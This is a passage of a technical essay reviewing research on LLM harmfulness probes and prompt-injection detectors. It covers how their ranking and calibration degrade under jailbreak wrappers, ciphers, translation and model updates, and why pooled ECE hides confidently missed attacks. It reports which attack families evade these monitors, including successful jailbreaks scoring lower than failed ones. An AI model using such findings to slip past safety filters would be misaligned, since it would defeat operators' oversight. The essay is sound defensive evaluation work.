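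Dataset identity and harmfulness also overlap in the activations. Fomin found that the 16 directions that best identify the dataset contain 9.2% of the norm of the harmfulness probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing these directions lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points on average, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. Apparently, a direction that only identifies the source of one dataset can carry evidence of an attack in another.

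Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting 14 suspected shortcut features from a related classifier changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because the remaining features compensated. Seven standard methods for improving generalisation also failed, and the best added only 0.7 points of accuracy.

### When the ranking survives

More recent results show better ranking. David and Fomin (2026), in the preprint *Prompted to Discriminate*, also left out one dataset at a time, but compared each left-out dataset's attacks with one shared pool of benign prompts. A linear probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.99 across all nine attack datasets and all three models, and between 0.92 and 0.96 on WildJailbreak, a large jailbreak collection. A left-out dataset may not be a new jailbreak family, though, because the remaining datasets may contain similar attacks. The Gemma probe also caught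 only 7.8% of WildJailbreak attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 0.96 on that dataset.

Several studies tested probes on the same two sets of plain harmful requests, and recall depended heavily on the training data. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, except for Doda's figures, which are ranges over three models.

| Study | Training prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench | Measure |
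|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets | 15% or 42% | 8% or 29% | Recall |
| Fomin | 16 other datasets | 91% | 43% | Recall |
| Doda | SafeSwitch training set | 99.2–99.8% | 96.2–100% | Recall |
| David and Fomin | 12 other datasets | 0.98 | 0.81 | AUROC |

The studies also differ in classifier and cutoff, so the training data can't explain every difference. But the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed doesn't always happen on plain requests. In Doda's tests, probes with near-perfect recall on plain requests still missed 13% to 36% of wrapped ones, so good results on new datasets don't show how a probe will handle new wrappers.

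The effect also depends on the language model. A new kind of attack may badly damage a probe's ranking on one model and barely change it on another. David and Fomin calculated the direction from the average benign activation to the average attack activation separately for each source of attacks. On Gemma, these directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. A direction computed from the other sources separated a new source's attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 0.74 on Gemma, compared with 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen.

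How a developer chooses w may also affect how well it transfers. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026), a preprint covering nine models, compared weights optimised by logistic regression with the difference between the class averages, combining scores from all layers in both cases. The optimised weights had the higher AUROC on familiar benchmarks (0.954 against 0.911), but the difference between averages separated the classes more reliably on the hardest benchmarks left out of training. One explanation is that optimisation exploits small differences between particular datasets, while large differences dominate the class averages.

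David and Fomin also improved the ranking by following the user's prompt with a short instruction to classify it and reading the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to about four points. On Gemma, it brought the attack directions from different sources close together, with an average cosine of 0.90. Meaningless labels, A and B, worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" for ranking, which suggests that asking for a classification matters more than naming the criterion. But they describe the gain as a better ranking, "not recalibration", and report that the probes' calibration offsets still differed between held-out datasets.

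## Measured calibration of internal harmfulness scores on shifted prompts

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, an August 2026 preprint, Luo, Deng and colleagues measured how wrong a frozen calibration map for an internal harmfulness score becomes on new prompts. They fitted Platt scaling on held-out source prompts, froze the map and applied it to nine shifted prompt sets. Recall and AUROC don't measure this calibration error.

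Their score comes from XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, rather than from a linear probe. They insert three learned vectors into the system part of the prompt, ahead of the user's text, and record the attention weight from the prompt's last token to those vectors at every attention head. Attention heads pass information between tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. XGBoost turns these weights into a score between 0 and 1. The vectors sit in the same place in every prompt, so a wrapper can't change where they measure.

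Luo and colleagues trained the trees on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset. One shifted set came from WildJailbreak. They made the other eight from held-out BeaverTails prompts by paraphrasing them, translating them into Chinese, French and Japanese, translating them out of English and back, and encoding them with three simple ciphers. They transformed harmful and benign prompts alike, so the transformation could not reveal the label.

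### Frozen Platt scaling on nine shifted sets

In the table, "frozen" means after the Platt map fitted on the source. AUROC is the same with and without the map.

| Prompt set | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, frozen | Brier, raw | Brier, frozen | Slope, raw | Slope, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.545 | 1.019 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.272 | 0.104 | 0.508 | 0.994 |
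| Paraphrase | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.202 | 0.135 | 0.320 | 0.626 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 1.488 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.170 | 0.434 | 0.847 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.123 | 0.234 | 0.192 | 0.419 | 0.819 |
| Japanese | 0.228 | 0.479 | 0.340 | 0.484 | 0.354 | −0.809 | −1.582 |
| Base64 | 0.507 | 0.708 | 0.283 | 0.682 | 0.262 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
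| Rot13 | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.236 | 0.650 | 0.242 | −0.011 | −0.023 |
| Caesar cipher | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.399 | 0.732 | 0.344 | 0.056 | 0.113 |

On the source distribution, the raw score was overconfident. Platt scaling brought the calibration slope close to 1 and cut the ECE to a fifth of its raw value.

The frozen map also lowered both ECE and the Brier score on every shifted set except the English round trip. (Luo and colleagues count only five improved sets in their text, but their table shows eight.) Yet it made the probabilities trustworthy on few of them, if any. The lowest ECE on a shifted set was 0.065, for paraphrases, seven times the source's 0.009. The others ranged from 0.123 to 0.399. An operator who saw only the 60% cut in WildJailbreak error might miss that the remaining error was 16 times the source's.

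The slopes explain part of this. The raw slope divided by the frozen one is about 0.51 wherever the slope is clearly different from zero, so the map roughly halved the log-odds. WildJailbreak, with a raw slope of 0.508, needed the same slope correction as the source, so its frozen slope is almost exactly 1. But its ECE is still 0.146, an error that checking only the slope would miss, so the probabilities must be too high or too low overall, or the calibration curve must be bent.

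Suppose only the slope is wrong, so that the correct log-odds are a straight-line function of the map's log-odds with an intercept of zero. Then a slope of 0.847, as on the Chinese set, changes a probability by at most 0.04, and a slope of 0.819, as on the French set, by at most 0.045. Both sets have an ECE above 0.12, so most of their error has another source, which suggests that a better temperature would not have fixed their calibration. A slope of 0.626, as on the paraphrases, can change a probability by up to 0.10. Apart from the Japanese set, where the slope is negative, the paraphrases are the only unencoded set where the slope could account for the whole error. Luo and colleagues' table doesn't list intercepts, which would have settled how much of the error comes from the slope.

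### How much comes from class balance

A change in the share of harmful prompts produces this kind of height error. To measure its contribution, Luo and colleagues reweighted every set so that harmful and benign prompts counted equally, then recomputed the metrics. Reweighting lowered the raw score's ECE on WildJailbreak from 0.366 to 0.149, so class balance explains a little over half of the raw error there. The remaining error is still four times the source's reweighted ECE of 0.036 and must come from changes in the scores within each class. The drop in AUROC from 0.985 to 0.850 is further evidence of such changes, since label shift alone could not have caused it.

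(The 0.149 is close to the frozen map's 0.146, but this is a coincidence. One figure is for the raw score with equal classes and the other for the Platt-scaled score with the original balance.)

With equal classes, a cutoff chosen on the source reached an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796. So the score could still support a good decision rule even though its probabilities were substantially wrong. This did not hold for every score. Luo and colleagues ran the same audit on six internal scores, including adaptations of published detectors, and the reweighted ECE on WildJailbreak ranged from 0.085 to 0.379. The score with the worst calibration ranked prompts better than one with an ECE of 0.167, but its source cutoff gave an F1 of 0.420 when 0.725 was possible.

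The English round trip is the most instructive failure because the frozen map quadrupled the ECE even though the ranking was as good as on the source and the raw probabilities were fine. Its probabilities were too cautious, with a slope of 1.488, but a slope error of that size can move a probability by at most 0.09. The ECE is 0.171, so the intercept was probably wrong too.

Class balance may be the reason. The trees were trained on equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, but 78% of the held-out source pool was harmful (2,671 of 3,445). A Platt map fitted to that pool would need to add about log(2671/774), or 1.24, to the log-odds. If the English set had equal classes, this addition would wrongly raise a benign prompt with raw log-odds of −4 from a probability of 0.02 to 0.31, while a harmful prompt at +4 would barely change. That would produce an ECE of roughly the right size, but only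 if the English set had a different class balance from the pool it came from, which is a guess.

### Where the ranking is gone

On the three encoded sets, AUROC is about 0.5 and the slope is near zero, so the score carries no information about harm. The frozen map still cut the ECE by roughly half or more, because the raw probabilities were extreme and wrong, and halving the log-odds made them less extreme. The lower ECE does not help a filter. Predicting 0.5 for every prompt gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the frozen map did worse than that on two of the ciphers and barely better on the third.

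The Japanese set has an AUROC of 0.228, so benign prompts usually score above harmful ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the translation software, whose Japanese output was unusually repetitive, with translated prompts 2.4 times as similar to one another as the English originals. They don't treat the result as evidence about harmful Japanese prompts in general, but it is still an example of a negative calibration slope, which no increasing map can correct.

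The ciphers also show why it matters to transform both classes. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the harmfulness score still seemed to work, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. But a statistic that measures only how evenly a prompt's characters are distributed, and so was detecting the encoding, reached 0.997 or more on the same comparison. Studies that wrap only the harmful prompts can overstate how well a detector ranks prompts in the same way.

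Setting a cutoff from benign prompts alone requires no labelled attacks, but it didn't transfer well either. Luo and colleagues used 500 safe source prompts to set a cutoff meant to flag 1% of benign prompts. It flagged 1.2% of benign prompts on the source but only 0.2% on WildJailbreak. It also flagged only 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, whereas a cutoff set with WildJailbreak labels would have flagged 25%. The benign scores had shifted too, so the cutoff was much stricter than intended.

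### Linear readouts of the same measurements

The Platt results are for the tree model. Luo and colleagues also trained two linear classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, on the same attention readings. All three had an AUROC of about 0.98 on the source. Across the shifted sets, the logistic regression averaged 0.55, the support vector machine 0.64 and the tree model 0.75.

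The 0.75 matches the trees' average over the six unencoded sets, so the comparison probably leaves out the ciphers. It does include the Japanese set, where the linear classifiers had AUROCs between 0.01 and 0.08. Without that set, the averages would be about 0.65 and 0.76 for the linear classifiers and 0.86 for the trees. The artefact exaggerates how badly the linear classifiers transfer, but they still do clearly worse than the trees.

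These are not linear probes in the usual sense, because they read attention weights instead of an activation vector. Still, source AUROC was a poor guide to transfer in this comparison, since three classifiers with the same inputs, the same training prompts and nearly the same source AUROC lost very different amounts under shift. If the linear classifiers had gone through the same Platt procedure, their calibration under shift would presumably have been worse than in the table, because a score with an AUROC of 0.55 ranks prompts barely better than chance.

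Performance on shifted prompts also varies with the language model. Luo and colleagues repeated the WildJailbreak test on four other models, training a separate detector for each. Across all five models, source AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, and WildJailbreak AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.85.

### A cutoff from one dataset on another

In an October 2026 preprint, Tsatsos tested linear probes on four models under a change of dataset, from XSTest to the toxic and alarming-but-benign prompts of OR-Bench. He did not use Platt scaling or jailbreak wrappers. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest and between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench.

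He then set a score cutoff that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The same cutoff caught 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

I would not attribute all of that drop to distribution shift. At the default cutoff, a score of 0, the same probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. The 90% cutoff caught far fewer, so it must lie above 0, and more than 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts must have scored above 0. That would be surprising for held-out prompts when AUROC is about 0.9, but normal for training prompts, which such a probe can separate perfectly. If the cutoff came from training scores, part of the drop is the usual optimistic bias of those scores, which calibrating on held-out prompts removes.

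The default cutoff doesn't have this problem, but it still transferred badly. A score of 0 corresponds to a raw probability of 0.5, so well over half of the flagged prompts should be harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. OR-Bench also has 655 toxic prompts, and only 41% to 58% of all the prompts flagged there were toxic. Toxic prompts made up 33% of OR-Bench and 44% of XSTest, but this difference accounts for a drop of only about 0.5 in the log-odds. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so an operator who tested only on everyday requests would not have noticed the failure.

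Replacing the language model can cause a similar error. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to a distilled version of the original model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, but the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming and were flagged by the probes rose to between 38% and 68%. This is what happens when scores rise together, since the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts pass the cutoff.

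### Probes that underestimate the stakes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, published reliability plots for probes on an unfamiliar distribution. Their probes read Llama-3.3-70B's activations and predict whether a conversation could lead to significant real-world harm, such as one in which a user seeks urgent medical advice. The set-up resembles that of a harmfulness probe, although high-stakes conversations don't necessarily involve harmful intent. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, where the mean AUROC was above 0.91.

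The plots cover three kinds of probe, including a linear probe on the average activation. Most of the curves lie above the diagonal, so the probes consistently underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. Calibration was worst on a collection of mental-health posts and a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the curve for the dialogues is mostly noise, since that set had only 86 test examples. On the mental-health posts the ranking was also poor, and they conclude that the probes had failed to learn what high stakes meant there. They report no ECE and fitted no calibration map, so the plots show only the direction of the error.

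McKenzie and colleagues discarded test conversations whose stakes GPT-4o rated as middling. This removed many examples for which a probability near 0.5 would have been correct, so it may also distort the curves.

McKenzie and colleagues responded to the miscalibration by avoiding probabilities. Their cascade treats the conversations with scores closest to the median as the ones the probe is least sure about, and sends them to a larger model. They did not center the rule on 0.5 because the probe was not most often wrong at that score. The median rule needs only the ranking and a record of recent scores. It works in their tests because half of every dataset is high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between the classes. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the median prompt would be benign, and the cascade would send obviously safe prompts to the larger model. They say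 they wouldn't recommend the rule for deployment.

### Confidence after the ranking has collapsed

A probe can lose all ability to rank examples and still give high-confidence scores. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this in a March 2026 preprint, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic online comments from a small Qwen model's final-token embeddings, scaled to length 1. To imitate an update of the language model, they added random noise to the test embeddings and rescaled them, without changing the classifier or the comments.

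AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.5. Accuracy fell to 52%, but the classifier's mean confidence in its predicted class only fell from 0.85 to 0.73, and its confidence was above 0.8 on 72% of its mistakes. Expected calibration error rose from 1.2% to 22.6% according to the preprint's text, but from 6.1% to 26.9% according to one of its figures.

As with any linear score, the noise ε adds w·ε, which can flip the score's sign but doesn't tend to bring it closer to zero. The sigmoid then turns a large score into a confident probability, whether the content or the noise made it large. An operator who tracks average confidence on unlabelled traffic would see a modest dip.

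The noise level at which the classifier breaks, 0.02, rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. They add noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, against an embedding of length 1.

Their other tests are harder to explain. In one, they add the same vector to every embedding. This adds the same constant to every score, apart from a small effect of the rescaling, so AUROC should hardly change. But they report that it fell to about 0.5, which makes me doubt that the simulation did what they describe.

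Real model updates also look much milder than Sahoo's simulated noise. Tsatsos found that distillation rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees but changed AUROC on XSTest by about 0.01 at most. A real update moves prompts in a coordinated way, whereas Sahoo's noise moves each one at random. I take the simulation as showing that a probe can stay confident after its ranking of prompts has broken down, but not as an estimate of how often updates break probes.

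### Isotonic regression on probe scores

No published study seems to have tested a frozen isotonic map on harmfulness-probe scores under distribution shift. The two closest studies, both preprints, look at whether a language model's answer is correct rather than at harmfulness.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained linear probes to predict correct answers to medical questions written in a textbook style. When the questions were reworded in three other styles, AUROC dropped by 0.095 on average. The study also fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on half of the held-out questions and measured the expected calibration error of both on the other half. It did this for each of four models in all four styles, which suggests that it fitted new calibration maps for each style. If so, the results don't show whether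 a map fitted on the textbook style stays calibrated on the others.

The other study, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), did freeze its isotonic maps, but its scores are a language model's confidence in its answers, not a probe's output. It fitted the maps on 500 labelled source prompts and tested them on two models under three shifts. In all six cases, the source-fitted map had a higher average loss than the paper's own method, which also uses unlabelled target prompts and additional inputs.

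The argument against using isotonic regression on harmfulness probes is therefore based on the theory and on the image studies, where the method did no better than temperature scaling under shift.

### Harmful intent and successful jailbreaks

Even a perfectly calibrated harmfulness probability gives only the chance that the user wants something harmful. Many operators also care about the chance that the model will comply, and Luo and colleagues found that higher values of their score tended to go with a lower chance of compliance.

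The test used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each written in a plain version and in one of five wrappers. Llama answered all of them, and a guard model judged the answers. Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. It also lowered the score's AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803, so the score was worse at detecting harmful requests when they were more likely to succeed.

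Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the AUROC for telling the 27 successful attacks from the 73 failures was 0.220, with a 95% interval from 0.109 to 0.343. Successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones. (This version of the score reads 20 attention heads. The version in the Platt table reads all of them, and its AUROC was 0.087.)

All 100 requests are harmful, so the correct probability of harmful intent is 1 for each. If a calibration map assigns them different probabilities, reading those differences as differences in risk would rank the requests in reverse order of risk. A Platt curve fitted to success labels on these prompts would need a negative slope.

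As a result, with a cutoff that flagged 5.7% of benign prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. The rate of harmful answers rose from 27% among all attacks to 35% among those that got through. The filter still prevented four harmful answers, which is about 2.6 times what random blocking would achieve with the same number of false alarms, according to Luo and colleagues.

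This distinction changes the cutoff in the first section's invented example, where passing a harmful prompt carried a loss of 19 and blocking a benign one a loss of 1, so blocking was better above a probability of 1/20. If the loss of 19 arises only when the model complies, and it complies with 27% of harmful prompts, the expected loss from passing one drops to about 5 and the cutoff rises to about 1/6. But prompts with low scores are more likely to succeed, so the operator would need a separate estimate of success for each prompt instead of a single compliance rate.

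Such an estimate seems possible. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same internal readings with success as the label. Its AUROC was 0.930 on held-out wrapped requests but fell to 0.725 on WildJailbreak prompts, so it also degrades under shift. In a related approach, *ProbGuard* (2026), a preprint, defines risk from the target model's output distribution and computes the ECE and Brier score of several detectors, including linear probes, against that quantity. An ECE from such a test can't be compared with one measured against labels of harmful intent.

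The reversal rests on small numbers and automated judges. A second judge counted only 14 successes among the 27, though the AUROC against its labels was also 0.220. The pattern held for Qwen, with only 10 successes, but not for Mistral, where the AUROC was 0.491. Mistral complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, so wrappers had little room to increase compliance. On 350 WildJailbreak prompts the AUROC was 0.359, below chance but much less extreme. It is safest not to treat a high score for harmful intent as evidence that an attack will work, or a low score as evidence that the model will refuse.

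## Why overall calibration error misses confident false negatives

Harmful prompts were common in most of the test sets behind the calibration errors reported so far. In ordinary traffic they are rare, so they barely affect an ECE computed over all prompts. ECE weights each bin by the number of prompts in it, and an attack assigned a probability near zero falls in the same bin as almost all the benign prompts.

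Suppose a filter receives 10,000 prompts, including 50 attacks to which it gives a probability of 0.01. Each of those 50 predictions is off by 0.99, but each prompt has a weight of only 1/10,000, so together the attacks add at most 0.005 to ECE. They may even lower it. If the filter gives 0.01 to all 10,000 prompts, ECE is 0.01 when none is an attack, 0.005 when 50 are, and zero when 100 are, even though the filter cannot distinguish attacks from benign prompts.

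*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a June preprint, states the general rule that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses contribute at most m/N to the pooled error. This limit shrinks towards zero as benign traffic grows. Biswas adds that ECE gives a confident miss and an equally confident false alarm the same weight, although a miss usually does the operator more harm.

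The Brier score is also insensitive to rare events, and the 50 attacks add only 0.0049 to it. Log loss responds more strongly, increasing by 0.023 if the attacks' predicted probability is 0.01 and by 0.069 if it is one in a million.

### Three injection detectors and a judge

Biswas tested four detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in text the model processes, such as an email. Three of them, ProtectAI-v2 and the 86- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, are text classifiers that read the input directly, so the results don't measure how probes behave. The fourth, the "judge", is a general-purpose Qwen model asked whether an input contains an injection.

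Biswas treated each detector's raw output as its probability, without fitting a calibration map. Biswas set each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of the benign prompts in a benchmark of direct injections, then kept it fixed. The table covers two sets of documents with an instruction added at the end. The "harmful" set has 60 attacks that insert scams or misinformation. The "hijack" set has 150 attacks that change how the model answers, for example by making it reply in another language. Both sets use the same 778 benign documents. "Pooled" ECE covers attacks and benign documents together, and "attack-only" error covers the attacks alone.

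| Detector | Attack set | Attacks missed | AUROC | Pooled ECE | Attack-only error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Harmful | 65.0% | 0.444 | 0.188 | 0.759 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Hijack | 69.3% | 0.424 | 0.239 | 0.850 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Harmful | 21.7% | 0.894 | 0.062 | 0.907 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Hijack | 69.3% | 0.625 | 0.159 | 0.997 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Harmful | 90.0% | 0.694 | 0.066 | 0.982 |
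| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Hijack | 96.7% | 0.585 | 0.159 | 0.995 |
| Judge | Harmful | 46.7% | 0.929 | not reported | 0.849 |
| Judge | Hijack | 80.5% | 0.909 | not reported | 0.992 |

Biswas highlights the third row, where the same scores have a pooled ECE of 0.062 and an attack-only error of 0.907. A pooled ECE of 0.062 shouldn't pass a calibration audit on this set, though according to the preprint it would pass a standard one. Only 7.2% of the inputs are attacks, so a detector that gave every input a probability of zero would have a pooled ECE of 0.072, barely worse than 0.062. The pooled error here is close to the attack-only error multiplied by the share of attacks, since 0.907 times 7.2% is 0.065. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, the same scores on attacks would contribute less than 0.001 to the pooled error.

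The larger Prompt-Guard-2, the row with the alarming contrast, also missed the fewest attacks. At its frozen cutoff, it caught 78% of the attacks but flagged 14.5% of the benign documents.

Distribution shift explains only part of these failures. On the direct injections used to set the cutoffs, the three classifiers already missed between 53% and 84% of attacks, and their attack-only errors were between 0.588 and 0.927.

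The judge's result on the hijack set is closer to a calibration failure, because its AUROC was still 0.909. The frozen cutoff had become too strict, flagging about 0.1% of benign documents instead of the intended 1%. Biswas calls the result a pure calibration failure that a better cutoff would repair, but I doubt that restoring the 1% rate would have repaired much. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal variances, a detector with an AUROC of 0.909 would miss about 88% of attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and about 67% at 1%. Real scores may not follow that pattern, and Biswas reports no retuned cutoff for the judge.

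Biswas ran the injections against two Qwen models, and about two in five succeeded. The injections that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

### Why "severity" is always near 1

Biswas's main metric, severity, is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks. It lies between 0.990 and 1.000 for every combination of detector and shift with enough misses to estimate it, while the share of missed attacks ranges from 1% to 97%. Biswas concludes that wherever these detectors miss attacks, they do so with near-certain confidence.

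Severity is nearly constant mostly because the three classifiers' cutoffs are so low, at 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028. A miss is an attack that scores below the cutoff, so 1 − p must be above 0.972 for every miss. Biswas acknowledges this floor and replies that the missed attacks' average scores are below the cutoffs by a factor of two to thirty. That is a fair point about the scores, but severity still had almost no room to vary. The preprint gives no cutoff for the judge, so its severity of 1.000 on every shift is even harder to interpret.

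### Why attack-only error can't replace ECE

The attack-only error equals one minus the mean probability assigned to attacks. It is zero only if every attack gets a probability of 1, which can't happen with a calibrated detector when the classes overlap. In the first section's ten-prompt example, the calibrated probabilities had an ECE of 0, but the five harmful prompts had a mean probability of 0.68, so their attack-only error is 0.32.

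A perfectly calibrated detector's attack-only error is its Brier score divided by the share of attacks, here 0.16/0.5. This error grows as attacks become rarer, because a calibrated detector must then give lower probabilities. In the worked example's new jailbreak family, benign scores are distributed as N(−2, 1) and harmful ones as N(0, 1). The correct map has an attack-only error of 0.22 if half the prompts are harmful and 0.84 if 1% are. A map corrected for the 1% share but still fitted to the old attacks scores 0.85, so the metric hardly distinguishes it from the correct map.

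Biswas describes the attack-only error as independent of the base rate. This is true for frozen scores, but the error a calibrated detector would get depends on the base rate, so there is no fixed standard for judging whether an error of 0.9 is bad.

A detector can also lower its attack-only error by scoring every prompt higher, even if this causes more false alarms. If it gave every prompt a probability of 1, its attack-only error would be zero. Biswas's table includes a milder case. On both document sets, ProtectAI-v2 has a lower attack-only error than the larger Prompt-Guard-2 because it scores everything higher, yet its AUROC is below 0.5 and it flags 40% of benign documents.

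A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities get the best expected score, and it loses that property when the evaluation covers only cases where the event happened. Weather and economic forecasters know this problem well. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all cases, the average logarithmic score (lower is better) was 1.22 for the ideal forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. Over only the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30. Biswas calls the Brier score on attacks a proper scoring rule restricted to attacks, but the restriction makes it improper. Grouping cases by the forecast, as a reliability plot does, avoids this problem.

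### How binning distorts ECE

Even without the dilution, ECE is hard to interpret when probabilities are small. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) compares two bins. In the first, the mean prediction is 0.49 and the observed share of positives is 0.50. In the second, they are 0.0001 and 0.01. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.0099, so ECE rates the bins almost the same, although the second prediction is too low by a factor of 100. For a filter, the second bin would mean 100 attacks per 10,000 prompts where the calibration map predicted one.

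Bins usually have equal width, so with ten bins, every prediction from 0 to 0.1 goes into the first. Bins with equal numbers of prompts also mix attacks with benign prompts. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks and there are 15 bins, even a detector that ranks every attack above every benign prompt puts all the attacks into the top bin with 567 benign prompts. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes a version of ECE that gives rare cases more weight.

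Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a case in which the joint reliability plot looks almost perfect although two of three groups of inputs are clearly miscalibrated. A probe's errors on two jailbreak families could cancel in the same way, which is the grouping loss described earlier.

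Binning can make the estimate of calibration error too low or too high. With unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), because averaging within a bin can only hide gaps between predicted and observed rates. In small samples, noise creates apparent gaps even when calibration is perfect. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues drew 200 predictions at a time from a simulated, perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that ECE with 15 bins was consistently too high. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated detector would have an expected ECE of about 0.09 on 200 predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an operator who tests a new jailbreak family on 200 prompts could see that value without any miscalibration.

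Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-count bins and two corrected estimators. One of these estimators uses as many bins as it can while the observed shares keep rising from bin to bin. It identified the best recalibration method for seven of ten image networks, compared with three for standard ECE. Roelofs and colleagues did not test the rare-attack setting.

### Reporting each attack family separately

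A more useful report gives each attack family its own row and compares that family's attacks with the same pool of benign prompts. Averages over benchmarks hide too much. Llama-Guard's average ECE of 0.285 in the tests by Liu and colleagues combines 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark with 0.681 on HarmBench's harmful requests. Some of that spread comes from the benchmarks' different shares of harmful prompts, so the report also has to fix a share π and weight every family to it. The log loss for a family is then

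log loss = π·(average of −log p over its attacks) + (1 − π)·(average of −log(1 − p) over benign prompts)

Because this score includes the benign prompts, it is proper at the stated π, and a detector can't improve it by raising every probability. The regression that gives the intercept and slope uses the same weights. Afrin and Shihab likewise rely mainly on log loss and the Brier score and treat ECE as a secondary check.

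The next table applies the scheme to the worked example with π = 1%. The map, logit p = 4s − 4.6, is correct for the known attacks at that share. The ECE column assumes unlimited data and infinitely fine bins, and "best log loss" is the log loss the correct map for that family would get.

| Harmful scores | AUROC | Intercept | Slope | Log loss | Best log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
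| Known attacks, N(2, 1) | 0.998 | 0 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |
| New family, N(0, 1) | 0.92 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| Same scores as benign, N(−2, 1) | 0.50 | −4.6 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.056 | 0.011 |

ECE stays near 0.01 or below even when the score can't distinguish attacks from benign prompts at all. Log loss rises sixfold for the new family and sixteenfold for the last one. Always predicting 1%, which requires no detector, gives a log loss of 0.056. The frozen map does barely better than that on the new family, despite an AUROC of 0.92, and much worse on the last family.

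The gap between the last two log-loss values is the loss that recalibration could remove. For the new family, a refitted map would cut the loss from 0.052 to 0.037, and the rest of the increase comes from weaker ranking. For the last family, refitting would only bring the loss down to that of the constant prediction. An evaluation therefore needs AUROC as well as the calibration measures. In Biswas's hijack set, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and the judge have almost equal attack-only errors, 0.997 and 0.992, but their AUROCs are 0.625 and 0.909.

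The intercept and slope need to be read together. A small intercept can mislead because the intercept changes with the share of attacks whenever the slope isn't 1. For example, scores with an intercept of −0.3 had an intercept of 2 when the classes were equal. A good slope isn't enough either. After Platt scaling, the WildJailbreak scores of Luo and colleagues had an almost perfect slope but an ECE of 0.146.

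A reliability plot for each family, weighted to the same π, should have logarithmic or log-odds axes. For the new family, prompts with a predicted probability of 0.001 are harmful 2.3% of the time. That point appears to lie on the diagonal on linear axes from 0 to 1, but the 23-fold error is visible on logarithmic axes.

The choice of benign prompts matters as much as the choice of attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, which are closer to harmfulness probes than Biswas's classifiers are. It set cutoffs to flag 5% of 200 curated benign prompts, then applied them to real users' prompts. The false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, and for one detector it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. Sampling error could account for rates up to about 9%, but most were higher. Computing a family's row against curated benign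 prompts would therefore make the filter look better than it is.

Each row should also come from a calibration map fitted without that row's attack family. Otherwise, the row only measures how well the map fits known attacks, and the operator learns nothing about new ones.

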